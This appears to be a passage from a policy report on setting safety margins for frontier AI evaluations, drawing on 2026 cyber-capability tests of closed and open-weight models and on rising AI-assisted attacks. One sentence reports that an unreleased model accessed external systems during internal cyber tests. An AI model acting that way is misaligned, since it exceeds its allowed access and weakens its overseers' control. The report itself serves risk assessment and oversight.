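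Evaluators also disagree about the starting pace. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, read the report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had crossed an early warning threshold, but agrees that they posed little catastrophic risk.

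In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) reports that Anthropic declared on 10 November that it had met the acceleration threshold. Anthropic based this on the progress it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A frontier-jump buffer is meant for acting on a forecast, since clear proof comes only after the jump.

Human research can also speed up progress. Anthropic's measure of progress steepened by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3 with Mythos Preview, the model behind the April 2026 jump in cyber capabilities, according to *Autonomy Threat Models*. Anthropic attributed the change to advances by human researchers. A developer therefore can't rule out a large jump by showing that its AI systems are not yet doing research on their own.

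Another response is to limit the pace of progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors without human researchers. An effective limit would reduce the margin that developers need. Enforcing it would require measuring the pace as progress happens, which METR found difficult even with unusual access to the company.

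### Models that outsiders cannot test

Public indices track the best released models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic had an internal model that appeared stronger than its top Mythos model and did not plan to release it. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Anthropic was already using this model heavily for software and engineering work. Anthropic called it a noticeable improvement, but a smaller leap than Mythos Preview had been.

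A developer can measure its margin from its own best model, released or not, but a government that relies on public scores has to add the lead that unreleased models have over released ones. If that lead is three months and the government reviews the frontier every six months, its margin has to cover nine months of progress. At 14 points a year, that is 10.5 points, compared with 7 for the six months between reviews.

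Unreleased models may pull further ahead of public ones. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that on 30 November Anthropic paused general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. A pause like this keeps new capabilities from customers and from rivals that might distil them. But if development continues inside the company, public scores will level off while its unreleased models keep improving.

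Models can also cause harm without being released. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal cyber tests. OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. Assessments done only just before release would come too late for this kind of risk.

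### Whether the catch-up rate is a safe upper bound

A cautious developer might still choose the catch-up rate. Recent estimates of it are mostly higher than central estimates of the frontier software gain, and researchers can calculate it from public data. If the rate is too high, the developer will test more often and strengthen its safeguards earlier than necessary, which seems better than missing a dangerous model.

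Frequent testing has drawbacks, however, as Anthropic found with its three-month schedule. The catch-up rate can also change for reasons unrelated to the frontier. If leading companies stopped selling access to their best models, for example, the catch-up rate would probably fall. A margin based on that rate would then shrink, even if the leaders kept improving as fast as before or faster. A developer that chose the older threefold estimate would have a margin too small even for ordinary progress.

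Building the margin from frontier estimates avoids these problems, even if the result is similar. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and software efficiency grows 50-fold, the top of the range that the ECI trend supports. Effective compute then grows 14-fold in six months, which corresponds to a margin of 11.5 points. The 60-fold catch-up rate gives 12. But if progress is 1.9 times as fast as the 40-fold case assumes, the margin would have to be 15 points, and neither estimate is wide enough.

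The developer should therefore base the margin on the compute planned for the next run, a high estimate of the frontier software gain, and an allowance for AI-driven acceleration. It should also allow for the time testing takes and for one unexpected technique. This could easily require a margin of 15 to 20 points, more than a year of progress at the recent trend of 14 points a year. A developer that can't accept so wide a margin can instead shorten the time between full assessments by running quick automated tests during training and doing a full assessment whenever they show a set amount of improvement.

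## Cyber capabilities in 2026 as a test of both buffers

In 2026, AI models became much better at breaking into computer systems, and some of that ability was soon available in models that are free to download. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tested models' cyber skills since 2023, measured both changes. Some of the largest advances AISI had observed came in April with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to the institute's July study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

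AISI tests models on narrow tasks and cyber ranges. In a narrow task, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. In a cyber range, which is a simulated network, it must carry out a long attack by itself. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish that range. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February, averaged 16. Mythos Preview also succeeded at 73% of expert-level narrow tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result applies to small, weakly protected networks that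 an attacker has already entered.

AISI then received a newer version of the same model, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second range in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. A developer that reassessed only when it launched a new model would have missed that improvement.

### Whether earlier trends predicted the jump

AISI tracks progress with a cyber version of METR's time horizon, based on an 80% success rate instead of 50%. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI estimated the horizon's doubling time at 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months by February 2026. Over six months, the horizon would grow 1.7-fold at the older rate and 2.4-fold at the newer one. The two April models were well above both trends.

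AISI couldn't tell how far above, because its tasks were too easy. On every attempt, Mythos Preview solved all six tasks that take an expert more than eight hours, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. The longest takes an expert 12 hours.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) measures the jump by combining about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a version of Epoch AI's capability index, the Cyber-ECI, and drawing a trend line through models released since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some people had thought the two models were equally good, partly because they were looking at results from an early version of Mythos Preview.

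The Cyber-ECI mostly measures exploit development, turning a known flaw into a working attack. The evidence of a jump in finding flaws is weaker. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for this work, so defenders were also searching much harder. In curl, which has been heavily audited, Mythos Preview found just one minor flaw. The startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. The April models were therefore better at developing exploits than earlier trends implied, but they may have been roughly on trend at finding flaws.

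### How far behind the open-weight models were

For its July study, AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks. They ranged from ones suited to a technically minded novice to eight that usually require at least ten years' experience. AISI used only 70 of its 96 tasks so that it could compare the results with older ones. The matches between open and closed models stayed the same when AISI used all 96 tasks and 20 times as many tokens.

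The best open-weight model was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On the narrow tasks, it performed about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of almost seven months. AISI therefore estimated an overall lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

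That range fits the best open model better than it fits DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier. AISI gives results from cyber ranges less weight because it has few of them. The results also can't show whether a model stops because it lacks a cyber skill or loses track of a long plan.

The open models were cheaper to run. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time:

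| Closed model | Cost per task | Open-weight model | Cost per task | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 | 45× |
| Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | 2.5× |

A 2.5-fold saving in four months works out to about 15-fold a year, close to Roodman's average of 13-fold for benchmark costs. The 45-fold saving would work out to thousands-fold a year, which is unlikely to last. Both comparisons use the developers' advertised prices, so they partly reflect profit margins. They also leave out the tasks that only the closed model could do reliably.

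The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar estimate for the same model. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) estimates that the model matches Opus 4.6 in cyber skills, a four-month lag, and GPT-5.2 in overall capabilities, a six-month lag.

CAISI's results also show that the gap between GLM-5.2, an open model, and Mythos Preview depends heavily on the test. GLM-5.2 nearly matched Mythos Preview on GPQA Diamond, a science exam, with 91% to 93%. On ExploitBench, which measures how powerful an exploit a model can develop from a known browser flaw, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview 57%.

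### Whether open models have matched the April models

Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out on 16 July, and UK AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested it together before the planned release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from The Last Ones, which the table shows alongside AISI's earlier results.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Average steps out of 32 | Complete attacks in 10 attempts |
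|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (closed) | February | 16 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested (closed) | April | 22 | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | June | 11 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 (open) | July | 17 | 1 |

Kimi K3 finished the range about three months after Mythos Preview first did. The buffer therefore lasted about three months if the dangerous capability is finishing such an attack at all, but it had not yet ended if the capability is finishing as often as Mythos Preview. The first definition may matter more when an attacker can make many attempts, at least against an unmonitored network.

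Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. It never achieved the most serious result, running arbitrary code on the target, while the best closed models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, from the security company Irregular, reports a similar pattern in the company's own tests. Kimi K3 was much more reliable than GLM-5.2 in long attacks but had no verified successes on the hardest set of problems.

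A month later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that, by Z.ai's figures, the model scored 84.5% on the CyberGym benchmark, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Epoch AI had warned in June that CyberGym scores were probably too close to the maximum to separate the best models. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 was behind both American models.

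Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all the improvement came from later training, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Estimates of compute based on pre-training alone would have shown no difference between the two models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai released the weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation.

In October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on the Cyber-ECI, 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier. The model launched in August, so its score matched the closed frontier of January or February, before the April jump. By that measure, open models had still not matched Mythos Preview six months after its release.

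GLM-5.3 was already capable of serious harm, though. Later that month, Epoch AI reported that the model could develop working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, from security fixes that users had not yet received. If costs kept falling 13-fold a year, each would cost about $77 a year later.

### Why the lags differ

The estimates for open-weight models now run from about four months to ten:

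| Source | Open-weight models | Test | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Released January to September 2025 | Internal evaluations | 6 to 10 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Narrow tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Almost 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Several cyber benchmarks | 4 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber-ECI | 6 to 7 |

Lyptus Research timed models on 291 tasks and put the lag at 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

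Part of the difference comes from the tests. GLM-5.2 kept up better on short tasks than on long attacks, where one failure can stop all further progress. The number of tokens matters too. Lyptus found that increasing GPT-5.3 Codex's token budget from two million to ten million raised the length of tasks it could handle from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At Lyptus's estimated doubling time of 5.7 months, that increase is equivalent to ten months of progress.

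The jump also distorts the lag. Mythos Preview was so much better than the February models that an open model could improve a great deal and still be closer to February's level than to April's. Yet a model at February's level is four months behind if it comes out in June and six months behind if it comes out in August. The higher estimate for GLM-5.3 is therefore not evidence that Z.ai had slowed down.

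These lags all describe the past. AISI warned that its July result did not predict whether open models would repeat the April jump, and there is good reason to expect a longer wait. If open models are six months behind the old trend and keep improving at its pace, they would match Mythos Preview, which was seven months ahead of that trend, after 13 months, in May 2027. They would match GPT-5.5, which was three months ahead, in January 2027. Given Epoch AI's interval for Mythos Preview, the date for matching that model could fall anywhere from January to November 2027. Open-weight developers might match both models sooner through distillation or a jump of their own.

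### The rise in attacks

Software makers used some of the time to issue security fixes. By September, they had been doing so at record rates for months, and officials had not observed a comparable rise in attacks, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). In early November, officials still saw no rise in attacks to match the number of flaws being discovered, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

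Three weeks later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency found that attackers were combining automated hacking software, originally made for security testing, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The two November reports may be compatible, because it takes time to recognise a rise and not every AI-assisted attack exploits a newly found flaw.

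The evidence doesn't support the conclusion that April's capabilities had reached criminals by September, although that was five months after the April jump and within AISI's range of 4 to 7 months. The best open models had not matched Mythos Preview by then. The tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the NCSC said that they gave typical attackers no new capability and that the weaknesses under attack were not new.

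The timing fits better with older capabilities becoming cheap. In June, GLM-5.2 had brought roughly February's level of skill to anyone who could run it, and the weights of GLM-5.3 followed around the end of August. Even this link is uncertain, because the NCSC did not attribute the rise to particular models. Better attack software or easier access to stolen accounts could have caused much of the rise. The current tools are also easy to detect, so defenders may be counting a larger share of these attacks than of others.

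According to the NCSC, ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly all of what it saw. This supports Toner's case for using the buffer to adapt, but it also shows that even if a software company fixes a flaw within the buffer, its customers remain exposed until they install the fix.

### How well each rate would have worked

A government could have tried to forecast the spread of these cyber capabilities with the formula for how long a smaller developer must wait before it can afford to match the leader. For a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget, the frontier software gain of fivefold a year gives a wait of 17 months. MIRI's catch-up rates give 10 months at 16-fold a year and 7 months at 60-fold. AISI measured a lag of 4 to 7 months. The frontier rate would have predicted a wait more than twice as long as that, and the highest catch-up rate would have been the closest.

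That success was partly luck. Nobody outside Z.ai knows how its training budget compared with Anthropic's, and its 2025 revenue was only $105 million, so a tenth may be too high an estimate. With a hundredth of the budget, even the 60-fold rate gives a lag of 13 months. AISI's 2025 figure of 6 to 10 months would have been a better guide than most of these calculations, and it requires no guess about budgets. For the attacks that the NCSC described, the price decline mattered more than either training rate, because the attackers only needed to run existing models.

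Neither rate would have given a wide enough margin for the April jump. With assessments every six months, a margin based on the old trend would have covered six months of progress. Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of that trend, so the margin needed to cover 13 months, or 9 to 19 months using Epoch AI's interval.

Suppose the old trend came from training compute growing fourfold a year and software improving tenfold. Replacing the tenfold rate with the 60-fold catch-up rate would make the six-month margin cover about nine months of progress at the old pace. Using a high frontier estimate of 50-fold would give almost the same result. Covering all 13 months would take a 54-fold increase in effective compute, or about 17 ECI points if cyber skills keep pace with general capability. A developer could have set a margin that large only by adding an allowance for an unexpected advance, such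 as another technique as powerful as reasoning training.

A second surprise may already have occurred. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that on 1 December the NCSC announced "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two models solved the hardest range AISI had built, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. This was less than eight months after Mythos Preview. If this advance also proves to be well above the earlier trend, a margin that allowed for one such jump a year would have been too small for 2026.
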